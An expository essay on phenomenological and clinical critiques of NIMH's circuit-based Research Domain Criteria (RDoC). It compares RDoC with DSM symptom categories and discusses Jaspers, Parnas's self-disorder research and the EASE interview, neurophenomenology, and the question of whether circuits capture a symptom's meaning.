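# Phenomenological and clinical critiques of circuit-based psychiatric classification

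## What is circuit-based psychiatric classification, and what was it meant to fix?

Psychiatric classification sorts mental illness into kinds, so that clinicians can name a patient's condition, researchers can study comparable groups and insurers can decide what to pay for. The two dominant systems are the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM) and the mental disorders chapter of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Both define disorders mainly by symptoms. Circuit-based classification would start instead from brain circuits, which are sets of connected brain regions or cells that carry out a function such as responding to threat or reward. Its best-known form is the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), a research framework begun in 2009 by the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the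 main federal funder of mental health research. Philosophers, psychologists and practising psychiatrists have argued ever since about what this approach leaves out.

### How symptom categories work

The DSM took its present form with its third edition, DSM-III, in 1980. It built on the Research Diagnostic Criteria, explicit rules from the 1970s for choosing patients for studies, and gave each disorder a list of symptoms and a minimum count. For major depressive disorder, the current edition lists nine symptoms, among them low mood, loss of interest or pleasure, disturbed sleep, guilt and thoughts of death. A patient qualifies with at least five over the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest or pleasure, if the symptoms cause distress or interfere with ordinary life. The ICD relies more on short written descriptions. *Toward the future of psychiatric diagnosis* (Cuthbert and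 Insel, 2013) traces this difference to the ICD's users, who work in health settings worldwide and have very uneven training.

Psychiatry adopted symptom counts to reduce disagreement between clinicians. Two psychiatrists with opposite theories of depression can still check for the same nine symptoms, which raises reliability, the degree to which different raters reach the same diagnosis. Even severe critics of the DSM grant this. In his blog post *Transforming Diagnosis*, Thomas Insel (2013), then director of NIMH, credited every edition with getting clinicians to use the same terms in the same ways, but he criticized the DSM's validity, the degree to which a category picks out a real and informative difference between patients. A diagnosis can be reliable without being valid. If doctors diagnosed "chest pain disorder" in everyone with chest pain, they would agree almost every time but would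 put heart attacks and heartburn in the same group.

In 1970 the psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, founders of the modern diagnostic system, proposed five ways to check a diagnosis: clinical description, laboratory tests, delimitation from other disorders, follow-up of patients over time, and family studies. The laboratory tests never arrived. David Kupfer, who chaired the task force behind the diagnostic manual's fifth edition, conceded this in 2013 in *Statement on the DSM-5 by David Kupfer, MD*. He wrote "We're still waiting" about biomarkers, biological measures that identify a condition, which psychiatrists had told patients for decades were on the way.

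### Why validity stayed in doubt

Some of the problems arise because diagnoses are made by counting symptoms on a list. Major depressive disorder can be diagnosed from 227 different combinations of symptoms, and two patients with the diagnosis may share only one symptom. For some other disorders, according to NIMH's *About RDoC*, two people with the same diagnosis may share none. A study that compares "depressed" with "healthy" volunteers may therefore average over several different conditions. The boundaries of the categories are also unclear. Many patients who meet the criteria for one disorder also meet those for others (comorbidity), and people one symptom short of a diagnosis closely resemble those who just qualify.

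Measurements also cut across the diagnostic categories. *Revisiting the seven pillars of RDoC* (Morris, Sanislow and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of psychotic disorders in which diagnosis was a poor guide to cognitive impairment, even though schizophrenia is known for severe cognitive impairment and bipolar disorder for disturbances of mood. In that study, 28% of patients with a schizophrenia diagnosis did no worse than healthy people on cognitive measures, within statistical error, while 46% of patients with psychotic bipolar disorder had moderate or severe impairment.

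Treatment does little to distinguish one diagnosis from another. Clinicians prescribe the same antidepressants for depression and several anxiety disorders, and antipsychotics for both schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Cuthbert and Insel quote pharmaceutical industry scientists who estimated that a typical marketed psychiatric drug helps only about half of patients, and who blamed this partly on diagnoses that group together illnesses with different mechanisms.

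Besides listing defects in the DSM categories, Insel argued that relying on them kept researchers from replacing them. Suppose a brain measure splits patients into two groups that respond differently to a drug, and each group includes some people with depression and some with anxiety disorders. The measure fails as a test for depression, so researchers who treat the DSM diagnosis as the standard of truth will discard it. Insel compared this to giving up the electrocardiogram because many people with chest pain have normal traces. On this view, the failure to find biomarkers is at least as much evidence against the categories as against the biological approach.

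The argument is a good one about the yardstick, but it gives much weaker grounds for expecting biology to supply better categories. Cuthbert and Insel contrast psychiatry with cardiology. They estimate that progress in cardiology since the late 1960s averted some 1.1 million American deaths in 2007 alone, while mortality from mental illness had not fallen. But they attribute psychiatry's record to several causes, including the brain's complexity and the difficulty of examining it directly, and a new classification would remove neither of these. Morris and colleagues add that medicine has matched treatments to biological subtypes most successfully where a gene leads directly to a mechanism, whereas the genetic risk for mental disorders is spread over many genes with small effects.

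### The RDoC matrix

NIMH's 2008 strategic plan called for new ways of classifying mental disorders for research, based on dimensions of behaviour and brain function. This led to RDoC. Researchers usually start with a diagnosis and look for its cause. Under RDoC, they first list the basic functions the brain evolved to perform and the neural systems that perform them, then study illness as a disruption of those functions. The disruption is a matter of degree and can go in either direction, so too little fear can be as much of a problem as too much.

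The framework's designers laid this out as a grid. The rows are functions, which RDoC calls constructs, grouped into broad domains. The original five domains were negative valence systems (fear, threat, loss), positive valence systems (reward), cognitive systems, social processes, and arousal and regulation. NIMH added a sixth, sensorimotor systems, in 2018, according to its own history, *Revolutionizing the Study of Mental Disorders*. Seven of the columns are classes of measurement, which RDoC calls "units of analysis": genes, molecules, cells, circuits, physiology, behaviour and self-report. An eighth lists experimental tasks. NIMH filled in the grid between 2010 and 2012 through a series of workshops, each with about 30 to 40 experts.

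NIMH's *RDoC Changes to the Matrix (CMAT) Workgroup Update* (2018) lists three requirements for including a construct in the RDoC matrix: evidence that it is a valid unit of behaviour, evidence that a neural circuit or system plays a primary role in carrying it out, and relevance to some aspect of mental illness. The second requirement kept out resilience and negative attributional bias, a habit of explaining events in pessimistic or self-blaming ways. The workgroup thought both were important for mental health, but too little was known about their mechanisms and their neural or genetic basis.

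Morris and colleagues describe a study that shows what the approach can find. Researchers asked patients with various anxiety disorders to imagine their own worst fears while recording their heart rate and startle reflex, then ranked them by the strength of their bodily reaction, regardless of diagnosis. Surprisingly, the least reactive patients were the most impaired in daily life. Morris and colleagues call the link with diagnosis modest, but about 70% of the strong reactors had a circumscribed fear such as a phobia, and a similar share of the weak reactors had a disorder of diffuse worry or misery. The bodily measure revealed a gradient that the diagnostic categories had hidden, though a patient's diagnosis still helped predict where they would fall on it.

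### One row, from gene to self-report

Loss of pleasure, or anhedonia, is a convenient example because both systems cover it. In the DSM it is one of the two core symptoms of depression and also appears in schizophrenia and other disorders. In RDoC it belongs with the reward constructs, which experts drew up in June 2011. NIMH's *Positive Valence Systems* (2011) records their work, including a construct for the immediate response to getting something good, which they named "initial responsiveness to reward attainment".

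| Unit of analysis | Main entries in 2011 | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | DRD2, DAT | Genes for a dopamine receptor and for the protein that clears dopamine away after release |
| Molecules | Opioids, endocannabinoids, orexin, glutamate | Signalling chemicals that the brain makes |
| Cells | None | |
| Circuits | Nucleus accumbens, ventral pallidum, parts of the prefrontal cortex and others | Connected regions active when a reward arrives |
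| Physiology | None | |
| Behaviour | Taste reactivity | Movements of the face and mouth in response to a taste |
| Self-report | PANAS, part of TEPS | Questionnaires on present mood and on pleasure in the moment |
| Tasks | Monetary incentive delay, gambling and guessing games | Games for small sums, often played in a brain scanner |

A researcher using this row might recruit everyone who attends a mood clinic, rather than only people with major depressive disorder. She could scan them as they win small sums of money, give them the pleasure questionnaire, and check whether a weak response in the nucleus accumbens goes with low ratings across all the diagnoses. If it did, she could test a drug on the people with the weak response. Morris and colleagues report a similar trial in patients with mood or anxiety disorders. A drug that blocks one type of opioid receptor increased activity in the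 ventral striatum (the region that contains the nucleus accumbens) during the anticipation of reward, compared with placebo. This increase was associated with an improvement in the patients' own reports of anhedonia. It is only one trial, and the association does not establish that the first change caused the second, but it connects a molecule, a circuit and a questionnaire as the grid's designers hoped.

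Other parts of the row have lasted less well. In May 2017 NIMH removed every named gene from the matrix, as it explains in *Update on Genes in the RDoC Matrix*. Most of them came from studies of single candidate genes, and the field had come to demand the much larger samples of genome-wide research. The experts of 2011 had also warned that patients may reach anhedonia through different behavioural, cognitive or neural paths. Even a sound measure of reward response might therefore group together people whose loss of pleasure has different origins, the same problem that RDoC finds in DSM diagnoses.

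The wording of the row also changed. The 2011 definition described pleasure responses as reflected in "subjective experiences", behaviour or neural activity. The current one, in NIMH's *Initial Response to Reward*, refers to neuronal activity and "verbal or behavioral responses". Its parent entry, *Reward Responsiveness*, describes the construct as primarily neural activity, which researchers can also measure through subjective and behavioural responses. The definition thus treats a patient's experience of pleasure as one indicator of a process that it places mainly in the brain.

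### The strong version

RDoC's first prominent statement, *Research Domain Criteria (RDoC)* (Insel, Cuthbert and colleagues, 2010), made larger claims than a grid of measurements requires. It set out three assumptions: mental illnesses are brain disorders, specifically disorders of brain circuits; the tools of clinical neuroscience, such as brain imaging, can identify what has gone wrong in those circuits; and genetics and neuroscience will yield biological signatures that supplement symptoms in guiding patient care. Circuits were the "primary focus", with research moving upwards from them to clinical differences between people or downwards to cells, molecules and genes.

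The paper included the individual, the family and the social context among its columns, called the existing data rudimentary and acknowledged that the whole effort might fail. It also did not explicitly make the reductive claim that facts about circuits fully capture the facts about symptoms. Many readers still interpreted it that way, and the text encourages that reading by calling mental illnesses disorders of circuits and arranging everything else above or below the circuit.

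Most people outside research heard of RDoC three years later, when Insel announced on 29 April 2013, weeks before DSM-5 was published, that NIMH would be "re-orienting its research away from DSM categories". Trials might now enrol all the patients at a mood clinic instead of only those who met the strict criteria for depression. Insel said RDoC was, for now, a research framework and not a clinical tool, but he also presented it as a plan to transform clinical practice. *David Kupfer MD Responds to Criticism* (2013), in Psychiatric News, reported Kupfer's reply that a biological system "cannot serve us in the here and now" and handed patients another promissory note.

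The two institutions publicly reconciled that May in *DSM-5 and RDoC*, a joint statement by Insel, the NIMH director, and Lieberman, the president-elect of the American Psychiatric Association. They called the two systems complementary and the DSM the key resource for present care, but they kept the underlying claim that mental illness would be best understood as disorders of brain structure and function.

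### The modest version

By 2022 the scientists in charge of RDoC described it quite differently. Morris and colleagues, most of them NIMH staff, write that the framework should inform future manuals and was never meant to replace them, and that its constructs do not by themselves define valid clinical conditions. They say that RDoC's designers chose "units of analysis" over "levels of analysis" to avoid implying reductionism, although the 2010 paper had used "levels" throughout. They treat the contents of the matrix as examples and worry that researchers have relied on it too heavily. Lifespan development and the environment are now equal parts of the framework, alongside the domains and the units of analysis. They also say that NIMH never stopped funding research on DSM categories.

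In Psychiatry at the Margins' *RDoC more than a decade later*, the psychiatrist Awais Aftab points out that the 2022 paper contains neither the phrase "brain disorder" nor the claim that circuits are the primary focus. He welcomes the change, attributes the earlier tone largely to Insel, and notes that much of the early criticism was aimed at Insel's version.

In 2026, NIMH's website still makes modest claims for RDoC. *RDoC Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* says that RDoC is not for diagnosis or clinical practice. Grant applicants may use DSM categories, and apart from occasional dedicated calls, RDoC projects compete for the same funding as other projects. But circuits keep some of their earlier priority. A construct still needs a neural circuit to enter the matrix, and NIMH's *Developmental and Environmental Aspects*, which calls development and environment equally important, still describes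 RDoC as the study of "circuit-based functional dimensions". It is also unsettled whether the constructs match the circuits. *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework*, by Quah, Jo and colleagues, starts from recent findings that RDoC is too unspecific or too broad for the brain circuitry it should describe.

An objection may therefore defeat the strong version but not the modest one. The complaint that psychiatrists cannot use brain scans to treat tomorrow's patients is decisive against any plan to drop the DSM now, but irrelevant to a framework that rejects such a plan. Similarly, an argument that no fact about circuits could amount to despair would refute the claim that mental illnesses simply are circuit disorders, but not a programme that only asks researchers to measure circuits alongside behaviour and self-report. A critic of that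 programme would have to show, for instance, that its rules for admitting constructs will keep missing things that matter to patients. The modest version is easier to defend because it promises less, and the original hope of better treatment depends on its results.

### Two meanings of "phenomenology"

The word "phenomenology" causes confusion throughout this debate because it has two meanings. When psychiatrists speak of the phenomenology of depression, they often mean only its symptoms, the observable and reportable features that a clinician can list. In that sense the DSM is a phenomenological manual. In philosophy, and in the psychiatry that draws on it, phenomenology is the disciplined description of experience from the first-person perspective.

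Loss of pleasure shows how far DSM symptom lists are from phenomenology. A clinician using the DSM judges, yes or no, whether interest or pleasure has markedly diminished for most of the day, nearly every day. A phenomenologist wants to know what has changed for the person, such as whether food has lost its taste or tastes the same but no longer matters, and whether a friend's visit feels like a burden or like something happening behind glass. Two patients could differ in all these respects and still meet the same DSM criterion. They could also give the same rating on a pleasure questionnaire, the kind of measure that belongs in RDoC's self-report column. A phenomenological critic in this fuller sense therefore objects to the DSM as well as to RDoC, and defending symptom lists against brain scans does not answer that objection.

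## What does a circuit description leave out about the experience of illness?

Karl Jaspers, a German psychiatrist and later a philosopher, argued for first-person description in psychiatry. He had worked in the laboratory of the brain researcher Franz Nissl. According to *Phenomenology yesterday, today, and tomorrow* (2023), he thought the brain sciences of his day claimed far too much. In *General Psychopathology* (1913), he set out to describe abnormal experience with comparable rigour.

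Jaspers distinguished explaining a mental disturbance from understanding it. Explaining it means finding its causes, as when a doctor traces a patient's low mood to an underactive thyroid, a cause she could not discover from the mood itself. Understanding it means grasping the patient's mental life from within, through what she says and how she behaves, including what the low mood is like and how it grew out of, say, her husband's death. Jaspers counted phenomenology as part of understanding.

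Jaspers did not expect understanding to replace the search for causes. In *Rediscovering Psychopathology*, Parnas, Sass and Zahavi (2012) read him as saying that psychiatrists should also study behaviour, test performance and the brain, but that a brain event interests them only because of its relation to something a patient lives through. The three, a psychiatrist, a clinical psychologist and a philosopher, wrote the article to mark the centenary of Jaspers's book. It makes three arguments that bear on RDoC, some stronger than others.

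### Three arguments from experience

A researcher who wants to find the circuit behind an experience must first identify the experience correctly. Parnas and his co-authors give the example of people who avoid others. One may do so out of suspicion, another out of melancholic self-reproach, and a third because she feels that others have access to her thoughts. A study that recruits people for "social avoidance" will group all three together, although the mechanisms probably differ. They write that this argument would hold even if brain events completely determined consciousness. *Schizophrenic Consciousness in the Light of the Phenomenological Epoché* (2026) also treats phenomenology as a constraint on neuroscience, not a substitute for it.

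This is a sound argument about where research has to start, but later findings can still change the first description. People described memory as a single faculty until neurologists met patients who could no longer retain new facts but could still learn new motor skills. Mario Maj, the editor of World Psychiatry, thought that RDoC might prompt similar revisions. In his editorial for the journal's 2014 forum on the framework, he suggested that neurobiology might explain the basic experience a patient tries to convey through a delusional statement, even if it could not explain the statement. Researchers would then need a closer description of that experience. But Maj also asked what would happen to symptoms that turned out to have no neurobiological explanation, and whether scientists would dismiss them as "invalid", as they had the DSM categories. Anyone who thinks the experience is what research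 should explain cannot dismiss it because neurobiology fails to explain it.

The second argument, from Parnas and colleagues, is that psychiatry has wrongly borrowed its model of a symptom from general medicine. In general medicine, a symptom points to a cause. A cough may lead a doctor to an infection, and the doctor can count and time the cough without asking what it means to the patient. Following Jaspers, Parnas and colleagues hold that a single experience always arises within "a total state of consciousness" and takes its character from the rest of that state, much as the same eyelid movement can be a wink or a blink.

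They illustrate this with "audible thoughts", a symptom that can precede or accompany schizophrenia. Normally, people know what they are thinking in the act of thinking it. A patient with audible thoughts loses this immediate grasp of meaning and has to attend to his inner words to find out what he thinks. This, rather than loudness, defines the symptom. A clinician who asks only whether the patient hears his thoughts will miss this change in how he relates to his own thinking.

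Taken to its extreme, this holism would make research impossible, since no two patients share a total state of consciousness. Parnas and colleagues hold a more moderate view, that researchers can study single aspects of an experience if they remember that the aspects depend on one another. This version of the argument is a stronger objection to attempts to match each symptom with its own spot in the brain than to current circuit research, which studies networks and can allow that symptoms affect one another.

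Finally, as with loss of pleasure, the same answer on a checklist can cover different experiences. When a patient says "I feel depressed", further questions may reveal low mood, irritation, loss of meaning, fatigue, racing thoughts or voices with hostile content. Another patient reports a feeling "as if there are electric vibrations in my spine". The words "as if" matter, because a patient who said he knew there were vibrations might be deluded. When Parnas's group studied 100 consecutive first admissions, a fully structured interview, in which every question is fixed in advance, missed so many schizophrenia-spectrum cases that he and his colleagues call its sensitivity prohibitively low.

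This last argument is weaker than it looks as an objection to circuits, because its direct target is the symptom checklist. Insel and Parnas agree about much of the damage that checklists do, but they disagree about the remedy. Insel looked for better categories in biology, while Parnas wants better descriptions before anyone turns to biology.

### The charge of "type-type" reduction

Parnas criticized RDoC more directly in his commentary for the World Psychiatry forum, "The RDoC program: psychiatry without psyche?" He argued that RDoC rests on "type-type" reductionism, the doctrine that each kind of mental state is identical with a particular kind of brain activity. On this view, hallucination is a certain pattern of interaction between faulty networks, just as the temperature of a gas is the average energy of its molecules.

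One can reject that doctrine and still believe that everything mental is physical. Every payment is a physical event, whether someone hands over coins or taps a card, but payments share no physical property, and a physicist could not identify them without knowing about money. Anhedonia may be similar. Each episode could be a brain event even if no pattern of brain activity occurred in every episode and nowhere else.

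Parnas bases the charge on the fact that Bruce Cuthbert, who then led RDoC, repeatedly named a "mechanistic understanding" as its goal while denying that it was reductionist. This is weak evidence, since a scientist can look for the mechanism that produces an experience without claiming that the experience is nothing but the mechanism. Cuthbert's denial, in the forum's lead article, is also inconclusive. He was answering critics who thought RDoC ignored social influences, and a framework could include the social environment and still identify hallucinations with network states. His description of the matrix is better evidence. He put circuits in the centre column and wrote that the columns for behaviour, physiology and verbal report "can be thought of as various circuit outputs". This wording does not equate experience with circuit activity, but it gives a patient's account of her illness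 the same standing as her heart rate.

Parnas then asked whether a typical patient with schizophrenia and a typical patient with bipolar disorder would have the same disorder if their profiles were identical on every neurobiological and neuropsychological measure. He clearly expects the answer to be no. A defender of RDoC could reply that the profiles would not match, because self-report is part of the profile too, or that a difference in experience would show up in the brain if the measurements were fine enough. Both replies are reasonable, but the first relies on what the patients say to tell them apart, and the second rests on the hope that future instruments will detect the difference.

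His commentary also appeals to the "explanatory gap", the philosophical problem of why any brain process should be accompanied by experience. That problem is real, but it applies equally to pain, which anaesthetists can treat without solving it. Parnas accepts RDoC as a legitimate programme of neuroscience, but objects to the strong version of it, which is a "grand design" for psychiatry as a whole.

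### One thought, experienced in three ways

Suppose three people are troubled by the same recurring thought, that their brother will die in a car crash. One has thought insertion, a symptom of psychosis in which a thought seems to belong to someone else. Another has an intrusive thought of the kind common in obsessive-compulsive disorder. The third has a vivid worry.

| Experience | "Do thoughts come into your mind against your will?" | What an interviewer might learn | What a scan might show |
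|---|---|---|---|
| Thought insertion | Yes | She is not thinking the thought; it arrives as another person's, put into her mind | Inner speech that her brain fails to register as self-produced |
| Intrusive thought | Yes | He finds the thought repugnant and fights it, but knows it is his | Alarm and efforts at suppression; inner speech registered as his own |
| Vivid worry | Yes | She pictures the crash and cannot stop, because her brother drives when tired | Alarm; inner speech registered as her own |

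The last column lists guesses. The one about thought insertion draws on a theory described in *Towards a Neurophenomenological Understanding of Self-Disorder in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* (Martin, Clark and Schubert, 2023). When the brain starts a movement or a thought, it may also produce an "efference copy", an internal signal that the brain itself caused the event, and so reduce its response to the event. If the copy fails, the person's own thought may feel foreign to her.

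A better checklist could replace part of the interview by including a question about whether some outside force puts the thoughts there, which should separate thought insertion from ordinary worry. But the man with the intrusive thought might also say yes, meaning only that it feels that way, and someone has to ask him what he means. A scan might well separate thought insertion from the other two. It might be less likely to separate the intrusive thought from the worry, because they differ mainly in whether the person rejects the thought or follows it through.

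Researchers could interpret even a perfect brain marker of thought insertion only because patients had described thoughts that were not their own. Without those reports, a researcher would see a difference in the response to inner speech and have no reason to connect it with whether a thought feels like one's own. But unlike an interview, an established marker might help with patients who are too ill to describe anything, or show that two separate faults produce the same strange experience.

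### What interviews about the self have found

Phenomenologists have also tested their approach on patients, mostly people with schizophrenia. In 2003 Sass and Parnas proposed that the core of the illness is a disturbance of the "minimal self", the unspoken sense that one's experiences are one's own. They considered hallucinations and delusions more superficial. Martin and colleagues describe patients who feel detached from reality, feel like passengers in their own bodies or wonder whether they truly exist, experiences that researchers call self-disorders.

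To measure self-disorders, Parnas and others published the Examination of Anomalous Self-Experience (EASE) in 2005, a semi-structured interview in which the interviewer must cover 57 items but may choose the wording and order. The items fall into five domains: 17 concern thinking and the stream of consciousness, 18 self-awareness and the sense of presence, nine the body, five the boundary between self and others, and eight changes in outlook on existence (Estradé, La-Torraca-Vittori and colleagues, 2026, *Basic Self-disorders Across Psychiatric Diagnoses and Risk Syndromes*). These domains help the interviewer navigate the items (Soerensen, Nordgaard and colleagues, 2025, *Self-disorders in schizophrenia spectrum disorders*). In the simpler scoring method, each item counts as present or absent, so the total runs from 0 to 57.

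Trained raters reach good to excellent agreement on the EASE. This matters because psychiatry had adopted symptom counts for the sake of reliability. But Estradé and colleagues caution that raters working from recordings may agree better than interviewers would in live assessments. Raters scoring the same recording judge the same answers, but interviewers who each talked to the patient might draw out different ones.

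Burgin, Reniers and Humpston (2022), in *Prevalence and assessment of self-disorders in the schizophrenia spectrum*, pooled 15 studies with 810 patients on the schizophrenia spectrum, which includes schizotypal disorder, a related condition without full psychosis. In the studies that used the EASE, these patients scored about 1.6 standard deviations higher than the comparison groups (Hedges' g = 1.604). If scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, about 95% of the comparison group would score below the average spectrum patient. The difference was about half as large (0.774) in studies that used an older instrument, the Bonn Scale. The odds of having self-disorders were about 5.4 times higher for spectrum patients than for the comparison groups. Results varied widely between studies, and some studies used healthy volunteers for comparison, who are easier to distinguish from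 spectrum patients than people with other psychiatric diagnoses are.

The 2026 analysis by Estradé and colleagues covers 38 studies and reports the groups separately. These are the results for the simpler scoring method:

| Group | Samples | People | Average EASE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia spectrum | 21 | 490 | 18.4 |
| High clinical risk of psychosis | 10 | 230 | 13.9 |
| Other psychotic disorders | 4 | 48 | 8.6 |
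| Other mental disorders | 8 | 231 | 8.3 |
| Healthy volunteers | 4 | 130 | 0.8 |

Diagnostic group accounted for about 70% of the variation between studies, and for 90% in the higher-quality samples. In a Norwegian study from Burgin and colleagues' review that bears closely on Parnas's test case, the average score was 25.3 in 57 patients with schizophrenia-spectrum psychosis and 6.3 in 21 with psychotic bipolar disorder. Cognitive tests had separated these diagnoses poorly in the study that Morris and colleagues cited in support of RDoC. A careful interview about experience can therefore reveal a difference that some laboratory measures detect poorly.

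One reason for caution is that other patients sometimes score high as well. A proposed cut-off of 11 points is meant to be highly specific to the schizophrenia spectrum, but a sample of 47 patients with panic disorder averaged 13.1, and one of 27 with borderline personality disorder averaged 14.7. Estradé and colleagues suggest that some of these patients had an unrecognized vulnerability to schizophrenia, or that their self-disturbances were "secondary" reactions to stress or trauma. They concede that the distinction between primary and secondary forms still lacks empirical support. Either explanation could be true, but if researchers may explain every high score outside the spectrum in one of these ways, no result could count against the theory.

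The other reason is that these comparisons rely on DSM or ICD diagnoses, which phenomenologists consider crude. Clinicians who share the Copenhagen group's view of schizophrenia may also be more likely to diagnose it in a patient with self-disorders. Estradé and colleagues, who include Parnas, acknowledge that interviewer expertise and local diagnostic habits could influence the scores. They found no statistically significant difference between Danish and other samples, but the test had little power. Follow-up studies avoid some of this circularity. In a five-year study of 121 first-admission patients, high levels of self-disorder predicted a later change of diagnosis to the schizophrenia spectrum.

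### Does a self-report column answer the objection?

RDoC's defenders can reply that its matrix included experience from the start. Maj pointed out that the experiential side of illness is represented because the constructs include "perception and understanding of self" as well as observable behaviour. Cuthbert's description of the verbal-report column mentions instruments that clinicians complete, so the column could in principle include an interview like the EASE. In the same forum, Assen Jablensky and Flavie Waters welcomed RDoC but asked for its self constructs to be extended to disorders of self-awareness, such as losing the sense that one controls one's own actions.

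These replies show that RDoC does not leave experience out altogether, but they do not show that questionnaires can capture it. A person can tick a box only for an experience she has already put into words, and Parnas and colleagues argue that many symptoms begin as a vague change in the background of experience and take shape as the patient talks. Several self-rating questionnaires for self-disorders now exist, but Estradé and colleagues report that researchers have not properly validated any of them against the EASE. Adding interviews to the column would fix much of this, though it would require trained staff and long appointments.

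The columns of the matrix can disagree. If a drug returns a patient's reward circuit to a normal response, but she says that food and friends still mean nothing to her, nearly everyone would say that she is still ill. This gives her report an authority over whether she has recovered that no other measurement has, and the matrix does not reflect this. Her authority is limited, since people forget, conceal and misdescribe their experiences, and she has no special knowledge of what causes her condition. But if her report is one circuit output among several, it is hard to explain why it should outweigh a normal scan.

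RDoC's requirement that every construct have a neural circuit raises a similar problem. A disturbance that clinicians can describe well cannot become a construct until it is linked to a circuit. Cuthbert noted that scientists may propose new constructs at any time, which makes the rule less rigid, but RDoC has no comparable requirement that the experience be well described.

### Joining descriptions to brain measures

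Descriptions of experience and of brain circuits can be compatible. Martin and colleagues reviewed 21 studies that related self-disorders to brain or cognitive measures. Among other results, stronger self-disorders were associated with greater connectivity within the default mode network, a set of regions that is active when people think about themselves. Martin and colleagues propose that the illness disrupts communication among the default mode network, a network that picks out important signals, and a network that handles demanding tasks.

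The model is still speculative. One study found less grey matter in the anterior cingulate cortex, part of the signal-picking network, in people with more self-disorders, while another found no link between related symptoms and the volume of the brain's midline regions. In the review, measures of source monitoring, the ability to tell self-generated events from external ones, explained 39.8% of the variance in self-disorder. According to Burgin and colleagues, the statistical model also included whether people were patients, at high risk or healthy, so part of that figure may reflect the difference between ill and healthy people. Still, these studies show that neuroscientists can work with a concept that came from listening to patients, as one would expect from the argument about knowing what to look for.

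The biologist Francisco Varela proposed a general method for such work, neurophenomenology, in 1996. Löffler-Stastka, Bednar and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *How to Include Patients' Perspectives in the Study of the Mind*. Researchers ask participants in an experiment open questions about what they experienced, sort the answers into categories, and have colleagues check the categories before using them to interpret the brain recordings. Descriptions of experience suggest hypotheses for neuroscience, and experiments can show that a description needs revising, a relationship Varela called "reciprocal constraints". Critics object that reflecting on an experience changes it and that much of mental life never becomes conscious. Varela answered the first objection by proposing to train both participants and researchers, but that is a lot to ask of people who are severely depressed.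 When Löffler-Stastka and colleagues searched for neurophenomenological work on depression, they found so little that they had to widen the search to phenomenology in general.

In *Phenomenology and Dimensional Approaches to Psychiatric Research and Classification*, the philosopher Anthony Vincent Fernandez argues that phenomenology can also use dimensions, as RDoC does. Phenomenologists have usually preferred to sort illness into types. Parnas, for example, has compared diagnosis to recognizing birds by their likeness to a sparrow, with the penguin as an atypical case. Fernandez's domains would be basic features of human existence, such as selfhood, the experience of time and relations with others. Each domain would apply to healthy and ill people alike, so the EASE could not be used as it stands, because its items already describe pathology.

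Fernandez uses the boundary between self and world as an example. Work by Sass and Elizabeth Pienkos suggests that this boundary can harden in melancholia and dissolve in mania. It can also weaken in schizophrenia, so a single rating of "weak boundary" would group mania and schizophrenia together. A closer description distinguishes the two, for example by the ecstatic or benign mood that accompanies the loss of boundary in mania. Fernandez's proposal shows that a dimensional approach need not start from circuits, and that a phenomenologist who dislikes RDoC's domains could draw up a different set.

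### How much theory goes into the interview?

Interviewers partly shape the experiences that patients report. Parnas and colleagues acknowledge that a symptom gets its final name by being put into concepts, and that the interviewer needs considerable knowledge to help with that. They recommend a two-year residency with weekly teaching. An interviewer trained in a theory of the minimal self may draw out real experiences that others miss, but may also lead a suggestible patient to describe a vague unease in the theory's terms.

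Some of the doubts come from within phenomenology. In *Examination of self patterns*, Daly, Ritunnano and colleagues (2024) complain that most work in the field has studied anomalous experiences in isolation from the person's relationships, culture and life story. The holism argument was aimed at symptom checklists, but here it also applies to a phenomenological instrument with 57 items. Daly and colleagues propose a minimally structured interview in which the patient helps decide what matters. That should reduce the influence of the interviewer's theory, but it would also make patients harder to compare, and the researchers do not yet offer a standardized measure.

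Preset domains can miss parts of a patient's experience. In *Phenomenology of Subjective Anomalous Experiences in People with Schizophrenia*, Mondragón-Benítez, Díaz-Castro and colleagues (2026) interviewed five patients in Mexico City using a related instrument that covers the experience of the surrounding world. Most of what the patients said fitted its six domains, but the researchers had to add a category for hallucinations and delusions with sexual content. Five patients are too few to show how common such gaps are.

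A contribution to *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* (2012) questions whether the central concept, the minimal self, is usable in clinical neuroscience. In autoscopy, people see a double of themselves and may seem to occupy two viewpoints at once or in quick alternation. The contribution argues that a single, immediately given sense of self cannot account for this.

Agreement between trained raters does not remove these doubts, because raters can agree simply by having learned the same theory, as doctors could agree about "chest pain disorder". In one test, a shortened, 20-item version of the EASE behaved largely as if it measured a single thing. This fits the idea of one underlying disturbance, but most of the people tested were on the schizophrenia spectrum. Stronger evidence would come from interviewers who had no attachment to the theory and did not know the patients'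 diagnoses, and from trials in which patients benefited. Estradé and colleagues found no study of how any treatment, drug or psychotherapy, affects EASE scores.

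## Can a circuit show what a symptom means, or whether it is a disorder?

Most experiences are about something, besides having a certain feel. A guilty person feels guilty about an act or an omission, and a delusion may be about the CIA. Philosophers use the term "intentional content" for what a belief, fear or wish is about. Some critics of RDoC doubt that a circuit can reveal a symptom's content. A separate doubt is whether a circuit can show that a person has a disorder at all, since the same state may be healthy in one situation and disordered in another.

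### The belief that one is worthless

RDoC relies heavily on animal research, because rats and people have similar circuits for functions such as threat and reward. The psychologist Howard Berenbaum objected that a framework built on such circuits would neglect much that is distinctively human. "One cannot study in rats the belief that one is worthless", he wrote. Morris and colleagues quote this passage in their review of the framework and reply that RDoC does not restrict research to functions that people share with animals, and that some units of analysis suit animal studies better than others.

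That answers the point about rats, since a researcher can ask people whether they feel worthless, but circuits still take priority. A belief in one's own worthlessness closely resembles negative attributional bias, which did not meet RDoC's requirement of a known circuit. Researchers may study the belief under RDoC only as part of a construct that met the requirement.

Unlike rats, people also tell stories to make sense of their lives. Kirmayer and Crafa (2014), in *What kind of science for psychiatry?*, argue that these stories help cause people's symptoms and recovery, and describe five ways this can happen. For example, a man who loses his job may conclude that he has always been a failure. He begins to notice every slight and to interpret tiredness as weakness. His goals change because he sees no point in applying for another job. He reinterprets his schooldays and his marriage to fit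 the story. When he tells it to his friends, they may start to treat him differently. He also draws on stories that already circulate in his society, about unemployed men or about depression. A diagnosis can affect patients in this last way when they come to understand themselves through it.

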